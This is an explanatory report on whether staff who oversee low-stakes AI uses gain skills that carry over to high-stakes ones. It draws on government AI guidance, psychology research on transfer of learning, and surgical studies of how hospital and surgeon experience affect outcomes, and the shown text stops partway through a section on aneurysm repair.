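# Does skill at overseeing low-stakes AI carry over to high-stakes AI?

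## Why organisations start with low-risk uses of AI, and what transfer means

Staged deployment means introducing artificial intelligence (AI) where errors do little harm, then extending it to uses where they do more. A government department might let an AI system write up its internal meetings for a year before letting one draft decisions about people's income. Regulators, development economists and AI companies all recommend some form of this, partly because they expect staff who learn to supervise AI on small matters to be able to supervise it on large ones.

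That supervision is usually called oversight, which means monitoring an AI system, noticing when it errs, judging what to do and being able to stop or correct it. Few researchers have directly tested whether skill at oversight carries over when the stakes rise. Psychologists have studied the general question of transfer, meaning how practising one task affects performance on another, for more than a century. Their vocabulary helps separate several things that the advice to start small tends to conflate.

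### Who recommends starting small

The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* advises teams to begin with "practical governance for low-risk and early artificial intelligence use". Each of its six practices has two stages. In the first, "getting started", an organisation makes a senior leader accountable for AI, keeps a register of its AI systems and builds in points where a human can pause a system or shut it down. In the second, "next steps", which comes as AI use expands, it stress-tests systems, investigates incidents and trains the people who oversee the systems. Because this training comes in the second stage, the first people to oversee a system will probably learn on the job.

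The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts more weight on experience. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* includes the principle "Gain experience in lower-risk applications." The FAA describes a continuum of acceptable risk, from scheduled passenger flights, where standards are strictest, to experimental aircraft and small drones, where they are most lenient. Engineers also grade each aircraft function by the effect of its failure, from catastrophic to no effect on safety. The FAA would allow AI first in functions whose failure would be minor, then in more critical ones as experience builds up. It calls that experience necessary for working out how to assure safety at the higher levels.

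Elsewhere in the roadmap, the FAA concedes that it "cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience" to oversee AI, because AI is so new. It therefore doesn't consider decades of certifying aircraft sufficient preparation for overseeing AI, yet it expects some years of experience with AI in drones to carry over to airliners. Both views may be right, because a drone algorithm that learned its behaviour from data has more in common with a similar algorithm in an airliner than with a hydraulic pump. But that is a judgement about similarity, and it could turn out wrong.

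The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends that organisations release AI agents gradually "to control the amount of risk exposure". These agents are systems that plan and take actions, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. Organisations might start by giving agents only to experienced users, or by using them only in lower-risk internal systems.

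OpenAI calls its own version iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and using the lessons to build the next. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is its term for systems generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI later wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system". It added, in a caveat that advocates of staging rarely repeat, that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the post because he thought it inclined the company towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).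 OpenAI still supports the approach. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out".

These bodies take different kinds of steps. The FAA moves from less critical functions to more critical ones, and Singapore expands the set of users and the systems that an agent can access. OpenAI moves from less capable models to more capable ones, so each step brings a new system, and what its staff learned about the old one has to hold for one that behaves differently. A department that gives the same AI model more consequential work has an easier problem, at least in that respect.

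### The harm claim and the competence claim

The case for starting with low-risk uses of AI rests on two largely independent claims. The harm claim is that early errors do less harm, and the competence claim is that practice builds competence that carries over to harder uses.

The harm claim is easy to defend, because beginners make mistakes, and a mistake in the minutes of a meeting does less damage than one in a pension payment. Singapore's remark about risk exposure is purely a harm claim. A firm that gives agents access to only a few internal systems has limited the damage they can do, whether or not anybody learns anything.

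Only the competence claim is in question here. The International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation that works with governments in poorer countries, states it most plainly. The IGC's *From promise to practice* advises governments to begin with low-risk internal uses while "building the necessary muscles" (policy, assurance and skills) for higher-stakes ones.

An organisation can accept the harm claim and doubt the competence claim, and its plans should look different if it does. The harm claim gives a reason to stay at the bottom of the ladder and none to climb it. Once the department moves on to benefit decisions, low stakes no longer protect it, and all it has left from the first year is whatever its people and procedures picked up. If they picked up little, the department is a beginner again, except that it may no longer think of itself as one. (Many projects never get that far.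 The IGC warns that pilots stall where rules and institutions are weak, and a stalled pilot leaves the competence claim untested.)

### What an overseer has to be good at

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks require it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. In their account, effective oversight depends on the people, the technology that supports them and the organisation around them. "Competence" is too broad a term for asking what carries over, so this report divides it into four parts, each of which would carry over only if something different stayed the same.

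Skill at spotting AI errors carries over if the errors in the new task look similar and occur about as often. Someone who reviews AI summaries of meetings learns, for example, that the system sometimes attributes a remark to the wrong colleague or invents an action point. Anyone who was at the meeting would easily notice these errors. It is harder to notice that a benefit decision applies last year's income threshold, because the letter reads well and the amount is plausible. Only a reader who knows the current threshold will catch the mistake.

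Judging an error means deciding whether it matters and how to correct it. This skill transfers if both tasks have the same standard of "good enough". A meeting summary only needs to give readers the gist, but a decision on someone's entitlement has to comply with the law. A reviewer who got used to letting small inaccuracies pass during a year of checking summaries would be wrong to do the same with entitlement decisions.

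Overseers need the means to intervene as well as the nerve. Gaube and colleagues point out that they must both understand when action is due and have enough control to take it. Correcting a sentence in a summary takes ten seconds and annoys no one, while halting a queue of payments may need a manager's signature and will annoy people. This part of competence would carry over only if the overseer had similar controls in both settings, and using them took similar effort and caused similar annoyance. Some evidence also suggests that spotting errors and fixing them are separate skills. *Transfer*, a review of training research (Reder and Klatzky, 1994), describes an experiment by Knerr and colleagues in which people who practised recognising correct flight paths got better at recognising them but not at producing them. A similar split appeared when students learned either to evaluate or to write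 pieces of a programming language. A reviewer who is good at spotting bad summaries may therefore be no help in working out what the right benefit decision was.

An organisation's records, its routines and the authority it gives overseers seem the most transferable part of oversight, because they don't depend on what any one person knows. The same incident form works for meeting minutes and for benefits decisions. Routines carry over if the same units still do the work and the volume is still manageable. Authority carries over least well. A clerk who corrects AI summaries may change anything in them, but the law assigns benefits decisions to a particular official, so the clerk's freedom to overrule the AI doesn't extend to those decisions.

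Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between layers of oversight. One person may correct individual outputs in real time, another may watch for patterns over weeks and call for retraining or redesign, and a compliance officer may enforce legal duties. An organisation can get by with only the real-time layer at low stakes, but it will then have no practice in the others when it moves to high-stakes uses.

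The Australian Government suggests matching oversight to the stakes, with "automated monitoring for low-stakes applications" and mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions. IMDA likewise wants human approval at checkpoints such as irreversible payments, so many minor actions would go through unreviewed. This is a sensible way to use scarce human attention, and the harm claim supports it, but it is hard to reconcile with the competence claim. If software monitors the low-stakes uses, staff don't practise human review there, and their first real reviews will be of high-stakes decisions.

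### Stakes, difficulty and similarity

Suppose a team in a government department reviews AI summaries of meetings, and a year later starts reviewing AI decisions on benefit claims. At least three things have changed.

The stakes have gone up. Stakes depend on how much harm an error does and how hard that harm is to undo. A wrong summary leads to an apologetic email, but wrongly refusing a family's payments can leave them without money for months, and paying them later doesn't undo the missed rent.

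It is also harder to do the new task or to tell whether it was done well. A reviewer can check a summary against a recording or their own memory. To check a benefit decision, they need the rules, the claimant's circumstances and some idea of what the file leaves out. The new task is only partly similar to the old one. Both involve reading fluent machine-written text against a source, but the sources, the errors and the people affected are different.

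Stakes, difficulty and similarity can change separately. If the same team reviewed summaries of child protection conferences, where a social worker will act on the record, the stakes would rise sharply but the task would be nearly the same. If it reviewed summaries of an engineering meeting full of jargon and cross-talk, which nobody would read again, the difficulty would rise but the stakes would stay low. If it checked AI illustrations for the staff newsletter, the task would be less similar, but nothing else important would change.

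IMDA's list of risk factors separates stakes from difficulty. It treats tolerance of error and reversibility as factors in the impact of a failure, and the complexity of the task as a factor in the likelihood of one. Its example of an agent in a setting that tolerates error is one that summarises internal meetings, which it contrasts with one that executes financial transactions. The Australian Government similarly warns that the same AI tool carries different risks when drafting marketing emails and when assessing job applicants.

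In real deployments, stakes, difficulty and similarity to the practised task often change at once. In the move to benefit decisions, stakes and difficulty go up and similarity goes down. If the team does badly on benefits, the cause could be pressure, the complexity of the rules, or the year it spent learning to catch a different kind of mistake, and each has a different remedy. Higher stakes alone need not hurt performance, since people often take more care when more depends on them. But Reder and Klatzky list stress and motivation among the differences between training and real work that explain why good performance in training may not last, so a rise in stakes can matter even when the task is identical.

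### Near, far and negative transfer

Near transfer is transfer to a task much like the one a person practised, and far transfer is transfer to a task unlike it in content, setting or complexity. Either can be positive, where practice helps with the new task, or negative, where it leaves people worse at the new task than if they had never practised the old one. A reviewer who has learned to let small inaccuracies pass, or that the AI is nearly always right, may show negative transfer.

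One way to put a number on this is the transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = performance of the trained group on the new task ÷ performance of a comparison group on the same task

A ratio above 1 means the earlier practice helped, and a ratio below 1 means it hurt. In an invented example, two groups review the same stack of benefit decisions, in which an examiner has hidden 50 errors. The group that has spent a year checking AI meeting summaries finds 33, and the group with no such practice finds 30, so the ratio is 33/30, or 1.1. If the practised group had found 27, the ratio would be 0.9.

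The number depends on the measure used. If we count the errors each group missed (17 and 20) instead of those it found, and invert the ratio because fewer misses are better, the same result gives 20/17, or about 1.18. The number also doesn't show whether anyone is good enough. A group that finds 33 of 50 errors still lets about a third of them through to claimants.

The choice of comparison group matters even more. Suppose another group had spent its year on old benefit files under an experienced caseworker, and now finds 40 errors. The summary reviewers score 33/40, or 0.83, against that group. So practice on summaries is better than no practice but worse than practice on benefit files. Advocates of staging tend to compare the summary reviewers with the unpractised group, but an organisation with a training budget should compare them with the group trained on benefit files.

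The theory of identical elements, which Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published in 1901, is the oldest still-defended explanation of why practice carries over. Under this theory, practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Thorndike and Woodworth were arguing against the belief that the mind is like a muscle, which hard exercise in Latin or geometry would strengthen for everything else. The IGC's metaphor of "necessary muscles" comes close to the view that Thorndike rejected.

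The shared elements are hard to identify in advance, and Reder and Klatzky collect experiments with very different results. Singley and Anderson taught people three text-editing programs and wrote down 107 rules that would simulate the work, some common to all three programs and some specific to one. The more rules a new program shared with an earlier one, the more of a head start people had. MacKay had bilingual speakers repeat a sentence twelve times, getting faster each time, and then say it in their other language. They said it just as fast, although nearly every mouth movement was new, because they had practised the meaning, which was the same in both languages.

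Logan and Klapp found almost the reverse. Their subjects did sums with letters (if A is 1 and B is 2, does A + 2 = D?) over 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems each. Each extra step of counting took about 486 milliseconds at the start and only 45 by the end. When the experimenters then switched to ten new letters, the time per step rose most of the way back to its starting level. People had memorised the answers to particular sums and had hardly improved at the method.

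Reviewers who spend a year checking AI meeting summaries may learn to trace each statement back to its source before accepting it, which reviewing benefit decisions also requires. Or they may learn only that this system garbles two colleagues' surnames and always gets the date of the next meeting wrong. Their skill would then be tied to the material they practised on, as it was for Logan and Klapp's subjects. In either case, an observer would see a team that seems to have become good at reviewing AI.

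People can learn something useful and still fail to apply it to a new problem. Gick and Holyoak gave people a story that contained the solution to a later problem, but few used it until they were given a hint that the two were alike. Charney and Reder suggested one reason for this. If training always makes it obvious which procedure applies, learners don't practise recognising when to apply it.

### Placing the example on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions

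"Near" and "far" suggest a single scale. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that this assumption had kept researchers quarrelling for a century over whether far transfer happens, because they were comparing studies that were far in quite different respects. Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions instead. Three concern what a person learned: how general the skill is, which aspect of performance should improve, and how much the person must recall or recognise unaided. The other six concern the distance between the setting where they learned it and the setting where they need it. Here is the team that goes from meeting summaries to benefit decisions:

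| Dimension | From summaries to benefit decisions | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A checklist for minutes is no use; a habit of checking claims against sources is | Depends on what the team learned |
| Performance change | The year mostly made reviewers faster; now they must be more accurate | Fairly far |
| Memory demands | Nobody tells reviewers which old lesson applies | Far, unless a supervisor prompts them |
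| Knowledge domain | Office business to benefit rules and household finances | Far |
| Physical context | Same building, same screens | Near |
| Temporal context | Days to a year after the practice | Mixed |
| Functional context | A convenience for colleagues to a legal decision about a stranger | Far |
| Social context | Colleagues who chip in with corrections to a reviewer alone with a file | Far |
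| Modality | Written text in both | Near |

These placements are rough, and another department's would differ. A manager walking through the office can see the two plainly near entries, physical context and modality, but mostly can't see the far ones, so a move like this can easily look smaller than it is.

None of Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions covers the consequences of an error, so their scheme has no separate place for a change in stakes alone. Functional context comes closest because it concerns a task's purpose, but two tasks can serve the same purpose even when an error in one would do far more harm. Barnett and Ceci concluded that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, that a single figure for the size of far transfer would be misguided, and that the critical conditions for many key questions had not been tested.

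### Kind and wicked settings

People also have to learn the right lessons from practice, and that depends on feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a setting kind if people get quick and accurate feedback on their judgements, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes his example of a kind setting, weather forecasting. Forecasters know a great deal about weather systems, have fresh data, and soon find out whether it rained.

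People who review meeting summaries usually learn of their mistakes quickly. Those who attended the meeting read the summary, and if the reviewer missed a serious error, someone will usually point it out the same day. Feedback on benefit decisions is much slower and less complete. A claimant who is wrongly refused may appeal, and the reviewer may hear about it months later, but many claimants will not appeal. People who wrongly receive money have little reason to report it. The reviewer therefore learns about a small, unrepresentative sample of their mistakes, and can work for years without having their confidence tested.

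Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer later defined the distinction in a way that bears directly on transfer, in a paper whose abstract Brooker (2019) quotes in an engineering essay, *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. People acquire information in one setting and apply it in another. The environment is kind when the two settings match closely and wicked when they do not. By this definition, even a year of excellent feedback on summaries can be wicked preparation for benefits, because the reviewers' sense of how often the machine errs may be accurate for summaries and quite wrong for benefits. They could not tell this from the summaries alone.

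A kind setting can still have high stakes. A payment to the wrong account can be serious, and the customer will call within the day. Conversely, an AI system that tags old documents for an archive nobody uses can mislabel thousands of them without a single complaint. People often don't trace errors that do little harm, so low stakes can themselves make a setting wicked. An organisation can correct for this, for instance by planting known mistakes among the summaries or by following a random sample of outputs to see what became of them. But that means paying people to look for errors that hardly matter, so the work is hard to justify in a budget and could easily be cut.

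## Whether surgeons and hospitals benefit from experience on other or easier operations

Surgery has some of the best data on whether experience carries over from one task to another. Hospitals record who operated, what the operation was and whether the patient died, so researchers can check whether patients do better when their surgeon or hospital has more practice at that operation, or at a different one. They call practice at the same operation focal experience, and practice at other, similar operations related experience. Checking AI summaries of meetings is at best related experience for checking benefit decisions, so the competence claim depends on how much related experience helps.

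Many of the studies concern pancreaticoduodenectomy, a rare and dangerous operation in which a surgeon removes the head of the pancreas and part of the gut, then reconnects what is left. Most surgeons who do it get little practice, and a lack of skill can show up in death rates.

### Hospitals that do many other operations

Patients who need a complex operation are generally more likely to survive at hospitals that do it often, so some health systems send them to a few busy hospitals. That policy assumes that practice at the particular operation is what helps. Urbach and Baxter (2004) tested this assumption in *Does it matter what a hospital is “high volume” for?*, using data on 31,632 patients in Ontario who had one of five major operations between 1994 and 1999. For each operation, they split the patients into two roughly equal groups by whether their hospital did many or few of that operation,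 and compared deaths within 30 days. Then they split the same patients again by how often the hospital did each of the other four operations.

Among pancreaticoduodenectomy patients, 19 of 332 died at hospitals that did many lung resections, compared with 47 of 354 at hospitals that did few. The odds ratio was 0.40, or 0.36 after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, where a ratio below 1 means lower odds of death at the busier hospitals. When Urbach and Baxter grouped the patients by how many pancreaticoduodenectomies their hospital did, the ratio was 0.76, a weaker association. A hospital's experience with lung resections apparently predicted survival after this pancreas operation better than its experience with the operation itself.

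| Operation | Odds ratio by volume of the same operation | Odds ratios by volume of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the oesophagus | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Bowel resection for cancer | 0.98 | 0.97 to 1.10 |
| Pancreaticoduodenectomy | 0.76 | 0.36 to 0.86 |
| Lung resection for cancer | 0.64 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Repair of an unruptured aortic aneurysm | 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.92 |

The two columns look much alike except for bowel resection, where volume made no difference. Busier hospitals did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons between different operations, though only five were statistically significant.

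The difference between 0.36 and 0.76 is uncertain, because only 66 of the pancreaticoduodenectomy patients died and the 95% confidence intervals (0.23 to 0.57 and 0.44 to 1.32) overlap. The cutoff between low and high volume was also just 5.4 pancreaticoduodenectomies a year, or about one every ten weeks, so some of the "high-volume" hospitals had not had much practice either.

Part of the overlap between operations comes from shared staff. The same thoracic surgeons remove lungs and oesophaguses, and hospitals that did many of one usually did many of the other (the correlation was 0.73). But hospitals that removed many oesophaguses were hardly more likely than others to do many bowel resections, and oesophagus patients still did about as well at hospitals that did many bowel resections as at those that removed many oesophaguses. Urbach and Baxter thought that large hospitals might share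 other advantages, such as intensive care units with full-time specialists and radiologists who can treat complications. If so, a hospital that does a lot of lung surgery is safer for pancreas patients because it handles complications better, not because removing lungs teaches surgeons to operate on a pancreas.

Allareddy and colleagues (2007), in *Specificity of procedure volume and in-hospital mortality association*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from American records for 2000 to 2003. They studied five procedures: heart bypass, unblocking heart arteries with a catheter, aneurysm repair, removal of the pancreas, and removal of the oesophagus. For each procedure, patients were more likely to die at hospitals that performed it less often than a recommended minimum. But the number of pancreas and oesophagus operations a hospital did made no difference to death rates among its heart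 and aneurysm patients, or vice versa.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Allareddy and colleagues compared operations on the heart and blood vessels with operations on the digestive system, which have little in common. They also adjusted for hospital characteristics, whereas Urbach and Baxter adjusted only for patient characteristics. If large hospitals do better at everything because of their staff and equipment, then the apparent benefit of doing other operations would mostly be an effect of hospital size rather than transfer, and adjusting for hospital characteristics would remove much of it.

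The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If government departments that ran low-stakes AI for years turn out to oversee high-stakes AI well, they may have learned from those years, or they may be large departments with good lawyers and plenty of auditors, which would have done well without that experience.

Some researchers doubt that volume matters much even for the same operation. *Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure of surgical quality*, by Damian LaPar and colleagues, reanalysed the 2008 records of 261,412 patients with a model that let risk vary smoothly with volume. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that they found no significant link between volume and deaths in hospital for four common operations. The patients' health accounted for most of the risk.

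The larger and more recent pancreatic studies do find a link, and they can separate the hospital's experience from the surgeon's. *Centre Versus Surgeon Volume in Pancreatic Surgery* (Annecchiarico, Loiaco and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including an analysis by Patel and colleagues of 50,519 pancreaticoduodenectomies for cancer. Within 90 days, 6.4% of patients died when both the surgeon and the hospital did few of these operations, 5.7% when only the surgeon did many, 4.0% when only the hospital did many, and 3.5% when both did many. Death rates were therefore more than two percentage points lower at busy hospitals and about half a point lower with busy surgeons. Busy hospitals may also get healthier patients.

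Small hospitals may be able to gain some of this advantage. Schell, Barcia and colleagues (2008), in *Pancreaticoduodenectomy*, studied 369 patients at four hospitals affiliated with one university in San Francisco and found no association between volume and outcome. They had expected this result if the smaller hospitals adopted the large one's expertise and care pathways. It fits the guess that records and routines are the part of oversight competence that transfers most easily, though 369 patients are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

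### What related operations are worth to a surgeon

Hospital figures can't show what any one person learned. Kc and Staats (2012), in *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts for ten years after a new kind of bypass operation arrived. In a conventional bypass, the surgeon stops the heart while a machine pumps the patient's blood. In the new version, called off-pump, the surgeon sews grafts onto a beating heart, which takes more dexterity. Because the operation was new, the data cover nearly all of each surgeon's learning.

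The surgeons did 6,516 off-pump operations, which Kc and Staats counted as focal experience. All their other heart operations counted as related experience. The statistical model in effect compared each surgeon with their own earlier record, and adjusted for the patient's health, the hospital and the date. The result was:

change in log odds of death = −0.00398 × focal operations − 0.00094 × related operations

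Each extra off-pump operation was therefore associated with about 0.4% lower odds that the next patient would die, and each extra conventional operation with about 0.09% lower odds. Dividing 0.00398 by 0.00094 gives 4.2, so about four conventional operations were associated with the same reduction as one off-pump operation. Doing 87 more off-pump operations was associated with 29% lower odds of death, and a surgeon would have needed about 370 more conventional operations for the same reduction.

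Heart surgeons do many conventional operations, so the small benefit of each adds up. The average surgeon in the study had done 91 off-pump operations and 321 related ones. By the same formula, the off-pump operations were associated with 30% lower odds of death and the related ones with 26% lower. Practice worth a quarter as much can still be useful if there is plenty of it, as there usually is with checking low-stakes AI output.

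The four-to-one figure is uncertain. It rose to about seven to one when Kc and Staats also adjusted for the variety of each surgeon's operations, and was about twenty to one when they left out the patients' health. Only about 230 patients died, or around 3.5%, which is few deaths from which to estimate a precise ratio. Focal experience still mattered much more in every version.

Variety mattered too. Surgeons did best with a moderate mix of off-pump operations, such as single, double and triple bypasses. With related operations, they did better with a very narrow or very wide mix than with a moderate one. Kc and Staats suggest that switching among a few other routines is distracting until people learn to manage them, but they didn't test this explanation.

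Nobody assigned patients to these surgeons at random, so surgeons whose early operations went well may have attracted more patients. Skill may therefore have led to experience, as well as experience to skill. To reduce this problem, *Comparison of Mortality Risk With Different Surgeon and Hospital Operative Volumes* analysed 9,136 American pancreas operations as if they had come from a randomised trial. The difference in 90-day death rates between higher- and lower-volume surgeons ranged from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on which of four hypothetical trials the analysis imitated. Because the estimated benefit of experience with the same operation varies so much with the method, estimates for experience with related operations deserve even more caution.

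Surgeons may also need some experience with an operation before experience with related ones helps. Sheetz, Nuliyalu and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Surgeon Case Numbers of Pancreaticoduodenectomies vs Related Procedures*, studied 1,028 surgeons in six American states. The 54 surgeons who did more than 12 pancreaticoduodenectomies a year lost 1.8% of their patients in hospital, compared with 4.7% for the rest. Many of the others often did related operations on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The researchers estimated how many more of these related operations a surgeon would need to do to match the high-volume group.

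Surgeons who did only one or two pancreaticoduodenectomies a year needed 27 related operations to catch up on deaths. But once Sheetz and colleagues adjusted for how many pancreaticoduodenectomies the hospital did, these surgeons never caught up, however many related operations they did. Surgeons who did 3 to 11 a year also caught up, and adjusting for the hospital hardly changed that. So related experience seemed to add to a moderate amount of practice at the operation itself, but it couldn't reliably replace that practice.

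When Japan's society of liver and pancreas surgeons certifies hospitals, it lets experience with one organ partly substitute for experience with the other. To get the top grade, a hospital must do at least 50 advanced operations a year, including at least ten on the liver and ten on the pancreas. Shindo, Endo and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Volume and Operative Mortality in Pancreaticoduodenectomy and Hepatectomy*, examined how death rates varied with this combined total across 47,088 pancreaticoduodenectomies and 27,358 major liver resections. At hospitals with 19 or fewer advanced operations a year, 3.1% of the pancreaticoduodenectomy patients died, compared with 1.1% at hospitals with 50 or more. For liver patients, the figures were 3.5% and 1.6%. The total includes the operation under study, so these figures don't show how much experience with the other operations contributed.

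An organisation could write a similar rule for AI oversight. It might count a reviewer's work on meeting summaries towards the experience needed to review benefit decisions, but also require them to review a minimum number of benefit decisions under supervision.

### Experience that makes surgeons worse, or stays behind when they move

Sometimes experience with a related operation does harm. A surgeon can remove a cancerous prostate through one large incision (an open operation) or several small ones (a keyhole operation). *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology*, a systematic review, describes two studies which found that surgeons experienced in the open operation learned the keyhole one more slowly, even though the organ and the disease are the same. In one, by Vickers and colleagues, blood tests pointed to a return of the cancer 12.3 percentage points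 more often among patients of surgeons experienced in the open operation. In the other, Hruza and colleagues concluded from complication rates that experienced open surgeons needed 700 keyhole operations to get through the learning curve, while surgeons with little such experience needed only 250.

This looks like negative transfer, perhaps because the experienced surgeons had to unlearn habits that worked in open surgery. It could also be a generational difference, if the surgeons without open experience were younger and had better keyhole training. Either way, knowing the old operation well did not guarantee learning the new one quickly, even though both had the same purpose and involved the same organ.

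The benefit of experience can also depend on where a surgeon gained it. Some of the heart surgeons in Massachusetts worked at more than one hospital, so Kc and Staats could separate the operations a surgeon had done at the current hospital from those done elsewhere. Past off-pump operations at the same hospital were associated with fewer deaths (a coefficient of −0.00456). Those at other hospitals had no measurable benefit and were associated with more deaths (+0.00426), but this harmful effect is doubtful because most surgeons had no off-pump experience elsewhere and the average was only nine operations. Surgeons with more experience elsewhere also seemed to learn more slowly from each operation at their current hospital.

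Experience with conventional heart operations carried over between hospitals better than experience with off-pump surgery. It was associated with slightly fewer deaths whether the surgeon had gained it at the same hospital (−0.00058) or elsewhere (−0.00036). Kc and Staats suggest that this is because general skills such as suturing are the same in any operating theatre, whereas off-pump surgery was new and each hospital was still working out its own way of doing it. A surgeon who moved had to get used to new nurses and anaesthetists, and perhaps to equipment from another manufacturer.

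AI oversight is also new, and organisations are still working out their routines for it. A reviewer who is good at it in one team may depend on a colleague who knows the system's quirks, or on a screen that shows the source next to the summary. If the benefits unit has different software and different colleagues, the reviewer will be less effective there. A department that wants to keep that skill would do better to move the whole team and its tools than to promote its best reviewer.

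### Surgeons who move from easy operations to hard ones

Liver surgery comes closest to staged deployment of AI. In a keyhole liver resection, the surgeon may take a small wedge from the edge of the organ or remove the middle of it, so beginners can start with wedges and work up to harder resections. Conversion, in which the surgeon abandons the keyhole approach and opens the abdomen, is a convenient sign of trouble.

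*The single surgeon learning curve of laparoscopic liver resection* (Tomassini, Scuderi and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 319 such operations that one surgeon in Ghent did over 11 years. Four experts helped score each type of operation from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest).

| Operations | Number | Average difficulty | Share with complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 91 | 3.8 | 11% |
| Middle period | 67 | 5.3 | 16.4% |
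| Last period | 161 | 4.7 | 14.3% |

The surgeon converted 7.2% of the operations overall, but 16.4% of those in the middle period, when difficulty rose most and operations took longest. No patient died within 90 days in any of the three periods, and the differences in complications could easily be due to chance.

Conversions would be expected to rise as operations get harder, so Tomassini and colleagues used a risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart to check whether the surgeon was doing worse than the difficulty would explain. The method gives each operation a predicted probability of conversion, p, based on its difficulty. The line on the chart starts at zero. After each operation, it rises by p if the surgeon didn't convert and falls by 1 − p if the surgeon did. Converting an easy operation with a p of 0.05 therefore lowers the line by 0.95, while converting a hard one with a p of 0.3 lowers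 it by only 0.7.

Suppose a surgeon does ten operations, each with a p of 0.2, so two conversions are expected. If there are two, the line ends where it began (8 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0). If there are four, it ends two points lower (6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.8 = −2). The line's height is always the number of conversions predicted so far minus the number that happened, so a falling line means the surgeon is doing worse than predicted.

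In the middle period, the Ghent surgeon converted more operations than their difficulty predicted. Practice on easier operations evidently hadn't fully prepared the surgeon for harder ones. Tomassini and colleagues call this period "pushing the limits" and attribute it to growing confidence. After about 160 operations, conversions fell, although the work was still harder than at the start. So the surgeon became good at hard resections only after doing many of them.

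The chart depends on accurate predictions. The difficulty score was based on which part of the liver the surgeon removed, and it left out scar tissue from earlier surgery, one of the two most common reasons for converting. If the surgeon also began to accept patients with more scarring, any extra conversions would look like poor performance on the chart. The choice of measure also affects when a surgeon seems ready for harder work. Blood loss began to improve after only 50 operations, so someone who watched only blood loss would have judged the surgeon ready much sooner than someone who watched conversions.

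Other surgeons have moved from easier to harder operations without a period of worse results. Navarro, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Stepwise development of laparoscopic liver resection skill using rubber traction technique*, reviewed 272 liver resections by surgeons who used a standard technique and followed a planned progression from simple operations to complex ones. Complications, blood transfusions and conversions to open surgery did not increase over time. Even so, after 53 minor resections, it still took another 21 operations to learn to remove the right side of the liver.

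Aldrighetti, Cipriani and colleagues (2019), in *A stepwise learning curve to define the standard for technical improvement*, analysed 1,032 resections at one hospital, which moved on to harder operations only after completing the learning curve for the easy ones. The conversion rate took 60 operations to reach its average at the easy level, but only 15 at each of the two harder levels. Experience with the easy operations probably explains some of this difference. But the average may be worse for hard operations than for easy ones, in which case reaching it sooner doesn't mean becoming equally good sooner. Instruments may also have improved over the series, which ran from 2005 to 2018.

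Neither hospital had a comparison group that started with hard operations, since that would have put patients at risk. Without one, nobody can calculate a transfer ratio or say whether progressing in planned steps explains why Navarro's surgeons avoided the peak in conversions seen in Ghent. Simulator studies can include such a group because a beginner's mistakes on a simulator don't hurt anybody.

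Steady results can also hide learning. *The Learning Curve for Pancreaticoduodenectomy* notes that surgeons accept harder cases as they gain experience, which makes their learning curves hard to define. In *401 consecutive minimally invasive distal pancreatectomies*, a study of keyhole operations on the other end of the pancreas, 10% of early patients had had abdominal surgery before, compared with 34% of later ones. Results were similar in both periods even though the later cases were harder, so the surgeons had probably improved.

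An easier first stage can also give false reassurance, as may have happened in LEOPARD-2, a Dutch trial that randomly assigned 99 patients to open or keyhole pancreaticoduodenectomy. According to Giuliani, Perri and colleagues (2023), in *Current Perioperative Care in Pancreatoduodenectomy*, every hospital in the trial did at least 20 pancreaticoduodenectomies a year and had already done 20 by keyhole. The organisers stopped the trial early because 10% of the keyhole patients had died from complications, compared with 2% of those who had open surgery. That is about five deaths compared with one, so chance may have played a part. But Giuliani and colleagues think the hospitals were probably still learning, and cite evidence that a hospital needs at least 80 operations to master the robotic version.

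Experience with open pancreaticoduodenectomy seems to help with the keyhole version. Annecchiarico and colleagues describe an American analysis of the first five keyhole operations at each hospital. The predicted death rate was 7.5% at hospitals that did five open operations a year and 4.4% at those that did 50. They also describe a Dutch programme in which experienced surgeons trained and supervised newcomers to the robotic operation, and major complications didn't get worse. Mastery still took about 84 operations. These hospitals needed practice at the new operation as well as the old one, and experienced surgeons to supervise that practice.

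### The same operation at higher risk

The studies above compare operations that differ in similarity and difficulty. None compares low stakes with high stakes, because a patient can die in any of these operations. Even a surgeon who botched one of the technically easier liver resections would have done serious harm. An organisation that lets staff practise on AI output nobody cares about can't assume that they will concentrate as hard as a surgeon does on a simple case.

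Aneurysm surgery comes closer to varying the danger while keeping the task the same. A surgeon can repair a bulging aorta in a planned operation, or as an emergency after it has burst. *Volume–outcome relationships in open and endovascular repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm* reports, from English records for 2006 to 2018, that 5.2% of patients died in hospital after planned open repairs and 31.4% after emergency ones. If planned repairs prepare surgeons for emergencies, surgeons who do more planned repairs should lose a smaller share of their emergency patients.

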